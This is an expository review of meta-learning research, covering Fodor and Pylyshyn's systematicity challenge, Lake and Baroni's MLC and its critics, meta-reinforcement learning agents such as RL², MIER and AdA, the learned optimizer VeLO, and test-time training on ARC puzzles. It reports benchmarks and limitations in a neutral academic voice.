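In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised a broader objection to neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, explain that a system of symbols has this ability by default, because it represents the sentence as a relation between three names and can put the names in any order. A neural network might handle one sentence and fail on the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but argued that nothing in its design guarantees or explains this.

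In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the objection with SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks were almost perfect on randomly held-back commands. They did very badly when the commands required longer action sequences, or combined a word with others when training had shown it only on its own. For example, a network could learn "jump" and "walk twice" and still fail on "jump twice".

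Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, found that meta-training solved several of the SCAN tests, but not the one that required longer outputs. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, developed this approach into meta-learning for compositionality (MLC) and claimed that it met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

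### A new grammar for every episode

MLC trains a transformer on small tasks called episodes, each with its own invented language. A language has four words that stand for colours and three function words that rearrange or repeat what is next to them. In one example, "dax" means RED, "wif" GREEN and "lug" BLUE. The function words are:

- "fep", which repeats the colour before it three times;
- "blicket", which puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it;
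- "kiki", which swaps everything before it with everything after it.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the reader first works out that "wif blicket dax" means GREEN RED GREEN. The word "kiki" then moves BLUE to the front, which gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

For each episode, a program randomly picks the colour words, decides whether each function word takes one or two arguments, and writes a pattern of up to eight references to those arguments. The network receives 14 study examples (instructions with their outputs), but not the rules, and has to answer 10 new instructions. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 such episodes. They also trained it to reproduce the answers to the study examples, which turned out to be important for success. They then froze its 1.4 million weights, so MLC is a black-box meta-learner.

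Lake and Baroni gave 25 people one language that they had kept out of the networks' training. People answered 80.7% of the new instructions exactly as the rules require. The chance of guessing even a two-colour answer of known length is 1 in 36 (2.8%). The best MLC network got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer, and 82.4% right when it sampled answers in proportion to their probability.

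The network's 82.4% is close to people's 80.7% partly because Lake and Baroni trained it to match their accuracy, using the correct answer only 80% of the time and answers with typical human errors otherwise. The perfect score is therefore better evidence that the network could follow the rules.

An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 study examples got none of the new instructions right in any of ten runs, even though Lake and Baroni used the test loss to choose when to stop training. They also pretrained the network on all the meta-training material, without study examples in its input, and then fine-tuned it, but its accuracy did not improve. As with the sine waves, the pooled material was contradictory, since the same word meant different things in different episodes.

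On SCAN, Lake and Baroni built each episode from the benchmark's own training commands instead of inventing a grammar. They shuffled the meanings of words such as "jump", "walk" and "left" but kept the meanings of "twice" and "around" fixed. They did much the same on COGS, where the network translates English sentences into logical formulas. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Test | Ordinary transformer | MLC |
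|---|---|---|
| SCAN, randomly held-back commands | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, 18 kinds of new word use | 6.08 | 0.87 |

However, MLC got everything wrong on SCAN commands with longer outputs and on three kinds of new, more complex sentences in COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when the study examples make a new episode resemble the training episodes, but does not by itself enable a standard network to generalize to other kinds of episodes.

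### The problem of incentive and practice

In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) use such results to argue more generally that ordinary training usually does not reward the behaviour that critics later test. Training on SCAN commands, for example, rewards correct translations of those commands but not using a newly learned word in a combination. Because the network has no incentive to acquire this skill and no opportunity to practise it, its failure does not show that networks are incapable of it.

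Meta-learning makes the skill part of the training objective, because the queries in every episode require it. Irie and Lake apply the same approach to forgetting. A network that trains on one task and then on another often forgets the first, but ordinary training never penalises this. If each episode instead presents two tasks in turn and scores the network on both, forgetting raises the training error. In an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, Irie and others used this method and avoided the severe forgetting that hand-designed methods had not prevented.

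Irie and Lake think language models get some of this practice from ordinary text, for example when an article introduces a new concept and soon uses it in a new context. But Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task despite being trained on an enormous amount of text. That score predates the much stronger models of 2026.

Irie and Lake agree with Peng that ordinary training leaves a gap and that meta-learning can fill it, but they attribute the gap to the training objective, not to the lack of a mechanism for adapting. They also accept that meta-learning inherits neural networks' weakness outside their training distribution, and that people usually have to design the episodes by hand.

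### Did the episodes contain the test?

Critics object that the designers build the structure needed for the test into the training tasks. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) makes this point about early meta-learning on SCAN, which required a family of grammars known to be structurally close to the test grammar.

Lake and Baroni's rule space contains 1,990 rules. A function word takes one or two arguments, each either a single word or a longer string, which gives six possible forms. Its pattern has two to eight references to these arguments and uses each argument at least once. That allows 7 patterns for each of the two one-argument forms and 494 for each of the four two-argument forms. With three function words per episode, training draws 300,000 rules from this set. It favours short rules, so the network meets most of the short ones many times under different names.

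Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had held back for validation. Only one contained a form of rule that had not occurred in training. In 178, the combination of three forms had also occurred in training. A retrained transformer answered 95.2% of the new instructions in these languages correctly, but this score measures performance on unseen draws from the training distribution, not on novel tasks.

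The success is still real, because the pooled network failed with the same material. The meta-trained network may have learned to apply rules in general, or only to put new words into patterns it had practised. Several tests favour the second possibility.

Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 random instructions in the language that Lake and Baroni had used with people, and tested the network on each one under every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 instructions and always wrong on 25. On one instruction, its accuracy was 62% when green was the colour that appeared only in isolation in the study examples and 16% when yellow was, although the rules treat all colours alike.

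Willkomm and colleagues varied the rules themselves. When they paired familiar forms and patterns that had never occurred together, the transformer was 95% accurate. When a rule had a property that training had excluded, such as three arguments or a function word in an unfamiliar position, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45%, even though the study examples demonstrated the changed rules just as often. For some unfamiliar positions, the network also could not reliably reproduce the study examples, so those cases are not a clean test of generalisation.

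Willkomm and colleagues' most informative experiment used only familiar rules. One function word, f, reverses its two arguments, and another, g, keeps their order. The study examples showed both words and their combinations in pairs. The order of the language's list of rules determines how to group the words. When f came first in that list, the transformer got every instruction with the sequence f, g, f wrong, mostly by treating g as another f. When the researchers asked for the inner part and the outer step separately, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. It also made no mistakes on instructions of the same length that used f three times.

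Someone who accepts Irie and Lake's argument could answer that the network needs more practice with such chains. These chains are rare in training, where 76.5% of the instructions use at most one function word. The failures on longer instructions also fit this explanation. Accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word instructions to 64.5% on eight-word ones, the longest in training, and to 16.3% on nine-word ones.

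Balancing the training examples does not always help, though. Lake and Baroni's network could learn from examples that a word means "repeat" a certain number of times if that number was between two and eight, but not if it was one or nine. Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it with all numbers from two to eight equally common, and it then struggled to generalise at all. When they left four out of training, it could not reliably learn to repeat four times, although it had been trained on three and five. A larger network is not an obvious remedy either, since Willkomm and colleagues doubled the width of theirs and gained only 2.1 points on the standard test.

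Extra study examples at test time can even reduce accuracy. A transformer that Willkomm and colleagues meta-trained with 15 study examples per episode was 88% accurate with 25 examples and 41% with 40. The network had apparently learned to handle prompts of about the length it was trained on, whereas least squares on the regression tasks would only improve with more data.

The objection that the designers supplied the skill is weaker for SCAN, where the shuffled episodes use only the benchmark's training commands, though the designers still had to know which words are interchangeable. *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize* (2021) requires less such knowledge because it builds its training tasks based on how similar sentences are. It improved a recurrent network on a hard version of SCAN about as much as a method that adds artificial examples, but it used no artificial examples.

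Nobody has given people the new tests, so they might also fail on f, g, f. Goodale and Mascarenhas doubt that people would fail to infer "four times" from the other numbers. Even perfect scores would not settle Fodor and Pylyshyn's original question of why minds are systematic at all. But Lake and Baroni claimed to have met the challenge, and their network does not even behave systematically on the rules it practised. Their results do support the more modest claim that practice can teach an ordinary network a skill it otherwise lacks. According to Willkomm and colleagues, adding the missing chains to the training would give the network one more practised structure, and whether wider training would remove the failure or only shift it to other structures is still untested.

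### Spatial puzzles

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) applies MLC to ARC-style puzzles on coloured grids. The study examples show geometric transformations, and the network has to apply them in new combinations. A small MLC network beat the general-purpose language models of the time and did about as well as language models that had received test-time training. The grids are all one size and the number of transformations is limited, so it is unclear how well MLC would do on more complex puzzles.

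Practice on combinations mattered here too. Willkomm and colleagues cite an experiment from the same work in which the network had to combine three transformations. Its accuracy was 87% after the usual training and 21% after training without demonstrations of two transformations combined.

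## Agents and learned update rules in unseen environments

In the earlier cases, the network received examples of each new task. An agent, a program that acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot's surroundings, has to collect them itself. At each step it observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error in one environment, which is slow. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reports that an agent needed nearly 40 days of play to master one Atari video game, while a human player needed two hours.

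Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many environments so that it can learn a new one quickly. The environments may differ in their rewards, such as where a robot should go, or in their dynamics, which are how the world responds to an action. Since the support set consists of the agent's own experience, the agent must learn how to explore as well as how to use what it finds. If it explores badly, even a perfect learning method will have little useful data to learn from.

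### A learning algorithm inside a network's memory

RL² is a recurrent network that receives the state, its last action, the reward and a signal marking the end of each episode. Its weights stay fixed within an environment. Its memory, an internal list of numbers, carries over between episodes and resets only when the environment changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly trains the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes in an environment, so early exploration is worthwhile if it raises later rewards enough. The trained network is a black-box meta-learner that learns by updating its memory.

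Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several levers. Each lever gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that the agent does not know. They compared RL² with hand-designed strategies, including the Gittins index, which is theoretically optimal for a closely related problem. They gave the Gittins index the true distribution of the probabilities. They scored each strategy by its average total reward.

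| Problem | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 levers, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² fell behind only on the longest problems. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched that strategy, so the weakness was in the outer training rather than in what the network could represent.

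All these test problems came from the training distribution, and a learned way of exploring can fail elsewhere. Suppose every training problem has two levers, one that always pays and one that never does. The best policy tries a lever at random, keeps it if it pays and otherwise switches for good. If the levers in a new problem pay 90% and 50% of the time, this policy ends up on the worse lever with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.30, and more pulls do not help because it has stopped exploring.

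MAML adapts an agent by gradient steps instead. The agent plays a few episodes with a learned starting policy, updates the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and plays again. The argument that this should cope better with unfamiliar tasks is the same as for sine waves. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (Mendonca, Geng and colleagues, 2020) identifies a drawback: such methods learn only from experience the current policy has just collected, so meta-training needs a very large amount of it.

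### Goals outside the training range

In a common test called Ant-Dir, a simulated four-legged robot must infer from its rewards which direction to walk. The reward at each step is the component of the robot's velocity in the goal direction. Most studies draw training and test directions from the full circle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-DT*, also ran a version in which the training directions covered 0° to 270° and the test directions came from the remaining quarter.

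Meta-DT learns from recordings of other agents. It first trains a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward. An encoder compresses the last four steps into 16 numbers that describe the environment, and the world model uses these numbers to make its predictions. A transformer then chooses the next action based on the same numbers and the recent history. The encoder identifies an environment by how it responds to actions, which is meant to stop the system from confusing the task with the recorded agents' habits. At test time, the transformer also receives the short segment of its own earlier play that the world model predicted worst.

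Meta-DT averaged a return of 413 on the missing quarter and 412 in the ordinary test. The four comparison methods scored between 142 and 282 on the missing quarter and between 247 and 287 in the ordinary test. Wang and colleagues attribute Meta-DT's result to structure that all the tasks share, such as the mechanics of walking.

However, no direction in the missing quarter is more than 45° from a training direction. A robot that always walked in the nearest training direction would on average earn this share of the reward of one that walked the right way at the same speed:

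$$\frac{1}{\pi/4}\int_0^{\pi/4}\cos\delta\; d\delta = \frac{\sin(\pi/4)}{\pi/4} \approx 0.90$$

Meta-DT therefore needed very little extrapolation to reach its score, although the robot still had to work out which side of the gap the goal was on. Scores were also low because the recordings came from agents that earned only a third to a half of an expert's return. When 30% of the recordings came from experts, Meta-DT reached 908 in the ordinary test.

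### Adapting a model and relabelling old experience

Mendonca and colleagues tested larger shifts with their method, MIER (model identification and experience relabelling). In one set of tests, a simulated cheetah had to run at 2.5 to 3 metres per second after training at speeds of up to 2.5 in the easier version and 1.5 in the harder one. Always running at the top training speed would miss the target by an average of 0.25 metres per second in the easier version and 1.25 in the harder one.

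MIER adapts a model of the environment because the more economical reinforcement learning algorithms are hard to combine with MAML. Those algorithms estimate the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, by repeating the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. One update passes information back by a single time step. An episode of 200 steps may therefore need 200 updates, far too many for MAML's inner loop. Predicting the next state and reward is an ordinary prediction problem, which a few gradient steps can handle.

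The model has weights θ and a short list of numbers φ, the context, which describes the current environment. Adaptation to a new environment changes only the context at first:

$$\phi' = \phi - \alpha \nabla_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat{p}(s', r \mid s, a;\, \theta, \phi)\big]$$

The expectation is over 200 to 400 steps of experience in the new environment. The policy takes φ′ as an extra input, which is enough for familiar kinds of environment. If the environment is far from the training ones, φ′ may be unlike any context the policy was trained on, so the policy may act badly even though the model is accurate. In that case, MIER continues to train the policy on stored experience from all the old environments, replacing the recorded outcomes with the adapted model's predictions.

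Suppose the ant once walked south-east at a speed of 1 while its goal was north. The angle between the two is 135°, so the reward for that step was cos 135° ≈ −0.71. If the new goal is south-east, the same step has a reward of 1 and becomes an example of good behaviour. When only the rewards differ between environments, MIER replaces just the rewards. When the dynamics differ, the policy chooses a new action in each old state and the model predicts the next state as well. The model predicts only one step ahead, which prevents its errors from accumulating. MIER also holds back a fifth of the new data and uses the model only if it predicts that data well enough.

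With equal amounts of training experience, MIER beat all the earlier methods on the harder cheetah test and on the quarter of ant directions left out of training, and matched the best of them on the easier cheetah test. All methods did worse as the goals moved further from the training range. Mendonca and colleagues also reversed the controls of some of the robots' joints. The last joint was never reversed in training and always reversed in the test. MIER again did best, but on the ant it only matched an earlier black-box method without the relabelling. These comparisons used three training runs per method.

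The relabelling stage is ordinary reinforcement learning on stored data, with no meta-learning. Mendonca and colleagues point out that it would also work with an ordinary model and a policy from any source, but they did not test that combination, which would have been the natural control for Peng's claim. Their results still suggest that much of the ability to handle distant tasks comes from continued ordinary training.

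### New skills for a robot arm

A new direction or speed changes one number in a familiar task. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced a benchmark that also tests new skills, using a simulated robot arm. Its simplest test, ML1, keeps one skill and changes only the position of the goal. ML10 trains on ten skills and ML45 on 45, and each tests on five others. As *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) explains, the test skills are related to the training skills but require new operations, such as opening a drawer after training on closing one.

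On ML10, RL² succeeded in 86.9% of attempts at the training skills and 35.8% at the new ones, while MAML managed 31.6% at the new ones. These figures are maximum success rates, so they flatter the methods. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports final rates instead, which were 21.0% on the training skills and 13.2% on the new ones. The average for the new skills conceals large differences:

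| New skill | Success rate | Related training skill | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 42% | Open a door | 80% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 20% | Sweep | 25% |
| Open a drawer | 4% | Close a drawer | 55% |
| Place an object on a shelf | 0% | none reported | – |
| Pull a lever | 0% | none reported | – |

The paper concludes that skills carry over best when they share mechanics. The drawer results show that sharing an object is not enough, perhaps because the arm can push a drawer shut but has to get hold of it to open it. Success on the new skills rose early in training, then fell as the agent specialised in the training skills.

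*Meta-World+* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between MAML and RL² on the new skills, and both had modest results. Current methods do better on ML1, and the paper suggests that benchmarks should include a wider range of tasks that combine skills in more ways. Ten skills with many goal positions each provide many tasks from a narrow range, like the many linear rules from a narrow cap.

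### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind instead trained on an enormous range of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) presents the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which works like RL² but uses a transformer as its memory. Its environment, XLand 2.0, is a three-dimensional world that the agent sees as first-person images. A program generates the terrain, the objects, the goal and a set of rules, for example that a yellow sphere and a black cube turn into a purple cube when they come close to each other. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. There are over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

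In each task, the agent has several trials of 10 to 40 seconds, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between trials. Most random tasks are too hard or too easy for the agent to learn from, so the training procedure selects tasks on which the agent can still improve. This worked much better than sampling tasks uniformly. Networks with attention could adapt in this environment, but a plain recurrent network of equal size could not.

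On 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution, extra trials raised AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. A control agent that trained only on single trials did as well as AdA on the first trial, so the benefit of training for adaptation appears in later trials. The DeepMind team also wrote 30 tasks by hand, kept them out of training, and tested AdA and human players on them. The median scores of both rose with more trials, and AdA improved at least as fast as the players did. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

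The hand-written tasks use XLand's own objects and rules, so most are probably closer to unseen samples from the training distribution than to novel tasks. One exception is Spacer Tool, in which the player must use one object to move another. People could solve it, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had hardly practised them. Games designed to be new to the player, such as those of ARC-AGI-3, are a stricter test.

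Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion raised scores on new tasks, and the gain was larger for a larger network. In their 2026 survey, Hoppmann and Scholz still present AdA as the culmination of the work that began with MAML and RL². They add that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that earlier researchers had to build in by special training, but that it is hard to tell whether these abilities amount to genuine meta-learning without more precise definitions and measures.

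### A bound on the loss in new environments

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves a bound on how much return an agent can lose between its training environments and new ones. Let P be the distribution of training environments, Q that of test environments, and n the number of training environments M₁ to Mₙ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss after adaptation is at most

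$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{2D(P\|Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\theta; M_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i; M_i \mid \theta)}\right)$$

Here θ is what the agent learned across environments and φᵢ is its adapted policy in environment i. I(θ; M) measures how much information θ contains about the particular training environments, and so how much the agent memorised. Its contribution normally shrinks as n grows. The last term measures how much each adapted policy depends on its own environment. D(P‖Q), the average of ln(P/Q) over training environments, measures the mismatch between the distributions. Adding training environments does not reduce it.

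Suppose γ = 0.99, so the return is at most 100. If an ant trains on three quarters of the directions and the test covers the full circle, then D = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29, and the bound allows a loss of 76 from the mismatch alone. If the test covers only the missing quarter, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, although Meta-DT lost no return in that situation. D depends on whether the two distributions produce the same directions, but not on how close the directions are to each other.

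Liu also splits the mismatch into differences in starting states, dynamics and rewards. The bound counts the differences in dynamics and rewards once per time step, at the worst state and action. In an episode of 200 steps, a divergence of 0.0025 per step can add up to D = 0.5, where the bound allows the loss of the entire return. The bound is a worst-case guarantee and predicts little about a particular agent.

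D is also infinite when an agent trains on the full circle and is tested on one quarter of it, which should be an easy case. Liu handles this with a separate bound for tests on a subset of the training tasks. Adding training tasks barely related to the test tasks can worsen that bound. More relevant tasks, and more data for each, improve it.

### A reinforcement learning rule discovered by machine

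The learning algorithm in RL² and AdA operates through a network's memory. Meta-learning can also produce a rule for updating an agent's weights, and that rule can then train new agents from scratch. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a method that discovers both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea on a much larger scale and reported the result, DiscoRL, in *Nature*.

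In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network replaces the hand-written loss function. Each agent outputs a policy and some extra predictions that initially have no set meaning. The meta-network takes these and the agent's rewards as input and determines how to update the agent. Its update rule is random at first. Hundreds of agents learn by this rule in parallel, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to improve their performance. The extra predictions came to carry information about upcoming events such as large rewards.

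Oh and colleagues discovered one version of their DiscoRL update rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then used it unchanged on two other families of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They discovered a second version, Disco103, on all three families together. They tested both on three more games: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These games differ radically from the training games in what the agent sees and can do. DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and the rule improved with more numerous and varied training environments.

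This comparison with strong hand-designed algorithms is good evidence that a learned rule can work outside the environments that produced it. But although the rule was not developed on these games, Oh and colleagues trained each agent in the game on which they scored it. The result therefore concerns how well agents learn with plenty of practice, whereas AdA had to adapt within minutes.

### VeLO, a learned optimizer

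An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes during training. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, replaced the usual hand-designed rule with a neural network U:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - U(g_t, \dots)$$

where w stands for the weights of the model in training and g for their gradients. U also receives other information, such as the current loss and the fraction of training completed. For each block of weights, a recurrent network generates a tiny network with four units per hidden layer, which computes the change to every weight in the block. The outer loop trained U to give a low final loss on a very wide variety of small learning problems. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, a TPU being Google's chip for machine learning.

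On 83 problems similar to its training problems, VeLO needed no tuning and trained faster than Adam, a standard optimizer, with a tuned step size. On more than 85% of them, it also beat a related optimizer for which Metz and colleagues had tried 1,000 settings. It often succeeded on unfamiliar kinds of problem too. It outperformed the usual optimizer for an object detector and matched a tuned Adam on a 200-million-weight model that played 46 Atari games.

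The failures occurred on problems very unlike those in VeLO's training:

- Size: performance fell behind tuned optimizers above roughly 500 million weights, whereas few training problems had even 5% of that number. On a language model with 8 billion weights, VeLO was unstable and did worse than an untuned optimizer that used a quarter as much data per step.
- Length: VeLO had trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a model that predicts properties of crystals, it was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 or more its results got worse even in absolute terms.
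- Starting point: VeLO had always started from random weights. When it took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately jumped.
- Kind of problem: in reinforcement learning with a simulated ant, VeLO reached a much lower reward than Adam with one algorithm. With another, the ant only learned to stand still.

The trouble with partly trained models matters for Peng's claim because fine-tuning starts from such a model. In this case, meta-learning produced an update rule that was worse at fine-tuning than an ordinary one. Some failures had simple remedies. On a language model with 100 million weights, many runs diverged until Metz and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights, but this gave VeLO a setting to tune, though it was supposed to need no tuning.

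Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six larger problems from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) later compared VeLO with standard optimizers at their default settings on MLCommons problems and found that VeLO neither reached lower losses nor trained faster. One possible explanation in the paper is that the original evaluation concentrated on the 83 problems, which resemble VeLO's training distribution more closely. If so, VeLO is less general than its developers claimed. That would make it harder to justify the 4,000 TPU-months used to train it, since that much compute is worthwhile only for an optimizer that works well on many other problems.

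## ARC puzzles and games: adapting to tasks made to be new

A language model may do well on a public benchmark because it trained on the same tasks. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles meant to be impossible to prepare for. People wrote every puzzle, each with its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores stay hidden. This first collection is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests and a yearly competition, added harder puzzles of the same kind (ARC-AGI-2) in 2025 and interactive games (ARC-AGI-3) in 2026.

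Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's technical report. A puzzle has at least two demonstrations, usually three, each with an input grid and an output grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver must work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. It gets two attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if every cell is right. Random guessing almost never works, because even a 3 × 3 grid has a billion possible colourings.

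Suppose each input in a puzzle shows several grey shapes on a black background, and one of them is red in the output. In the first demonstration, that shape is both the largest and the leftmost, so either property could be the rule. In the second, the leftmost shape is small and stays grey, which leaves size. The solver must then copy the test input with its largest shape in red. The demonstrations are the support set and the test input is the query.

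The puzzles require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple counting, which children typically have by age four. They require no language or facts about the world. Two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them, but 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

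ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles. The semi-private set tests commercial models through their developers' servers, so its puzzles could leak. The private set tests only competition entries that run offline.

### Test-time training

Examples in the prompt were not enough for early language models. Chollet's figures, which Willison (2024) quotes, are 0% on ARC-AGI-1 for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) therefore let the weights change as well, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They first fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on computer-generated puzzles. For each test puzzle they then did the following:

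1. Remove one demonstration and treat it as a practice question with a known answer, leaving the others as its demonstrations. Three demonstrations give three practice questions, or six if the order of the remaining two also varies.
2. Flip, rotate and recolour these practice puzzles. The eight ways of flipping and rotating a grid turn six into 48, and colour swaps add many more, up to a limit of 250.
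3. Take a few gradient steps that lower the error on the practice questions.
4. Answer the real question in several flipped and rotated versions, undo the changes, and let the answers vote. The top two become the two attempts.
5. Discard the weight changes before the next puzzle.

Swapping colours may change a puzzle's rule. If red and blue trade places throughout the example above, the largest shape turns blue instead of red. The new puzzle is still consistent, so it is useful for practice.

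If the puzzle has K demonstrations (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K) and t stands for one of the transformations, the main part of the loss in step 3 is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_\theta\Big(t(y_j)\;\Big|\;\{t(x_k),\,t(y_k)\}_{k\neq j},\; t(x_j)\Big)$$

where p_θ is the probability that the model gives to the correct grid. Only a small adapter changes. It consists of two thin matrices A and B for each weight matrix W, and the model computes with W + AB in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

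On 80 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1's public validation set, test-time training raised the accuracy of the smallest model from 5% to 29%. The model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the flips, rotations and colour swaps, 38% fewer when it was trained on single input-output pairs with no other demonstrations in its input, and 24% fewer when all the test puzzles shared one adapter. The 8-billion-weight model reached 53.0% on the whole validation set, and 61.9% when combined with a system that searches for programs. These puzzles had been public for years, so Llama's training text may have contained some of them.

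Steps 1 to 3 are an inner loop like MAML's, but in their earlier fine-tuning Akyürek and colleagues did not choose starting weights to suit that loop. Their method combines ordinary fine-tuning with examples in the prompt and produces more training data from each example.

### Wrong labels and larger budgets

The gain from test-time training seems to depend on the correct outputs in the demonstrations, and not merely on getting the model used to the size and look of the grids. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested this in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, using 40 ARC puzzles and Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The model solved 2% of the puzzles without test-time training and 10% with it. When they randomised the outputs in the demonstrations but kept the structure of the grids, it again solved 2%. But the gain was only from about one puzzle to four, and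 they ran the experiment only once.

Schwoebel and colleagues' test of learning across tasks is more reliable. They used List Functions, a collection of tasks that each require inferring a rule for turning one list into another. They trained a single adapter on 128 of these tasks and tested it on 60 others. It scored 40%, compared with 6% after training with wrong labels, averaged over three runs. The same approach barely worked on ARC, where training on 200 puzzles raised accuracy on other puzzles from 3% to 5%. They attribute this to each ARC puzzle having a new rule, so that little of what a shared adapter learns transfers to other puzzles.

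In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) measured how much a model gains from training on other puzzles and how much from training on the test puzzle. They used two small networks that had never trained on text. VARC has 18 million weights and treats a grid as a picture. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million and keeps a draft answer and a separate working state. The same network revises the working state several times, then the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

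The budget for test-time training is the number of examples the network processes:

$$B = D \times V \times P$$

where D is the number of demonstrations, V the number of transformed variants of the puzzle and P the number of times the network sees each. With three demonstrations, 51 variants and 100 repetitions, B is 15,300. With 1,001 variants it is 300,300. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck crossed five levels of earlier training on ARC's public training puzzles with four kinds of test-time budget. The table gives the percentage of ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation puzzles solved, with no earlier training and with the level that led to the best result for both networks.

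| Network and earlier training | 51 variants, B = 15,300 | 51 variants, B = 300,300 | 1,001 variants, B = 15,300 | 1,001 variants, B = 300,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VARC, none | 26.1 | 34.4 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| VARC, training puzzles | 34.3 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 36.8 |
| TRM, none | 2.4 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| TRM, training puzzles | 29.0 | 33.4 | 31.4 | 37.5 |

The larger test-time budget helped in every comparison, but it increased VARC's time per puzzle from two minutes to about 29. These networks could have learned across tasks only during earlier training on other puzzles, which raised TRM's best score by 18 points and VARC's by less than five. Most of VARC's success came from practice on the test puzzle itself and from knowledge its designers built in, such as the fact that a rotated puzzle is still valid. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

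Published scores for both networks are higher, partly because the networks trained on more data. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) reports 54.5% for VARC, which had also trained on hundreds of thousands of extra examples generated for the training puzzles. TRM scored about 45% in its published results, but it had trained on the demonstrations of the test puzzles together with all the others.

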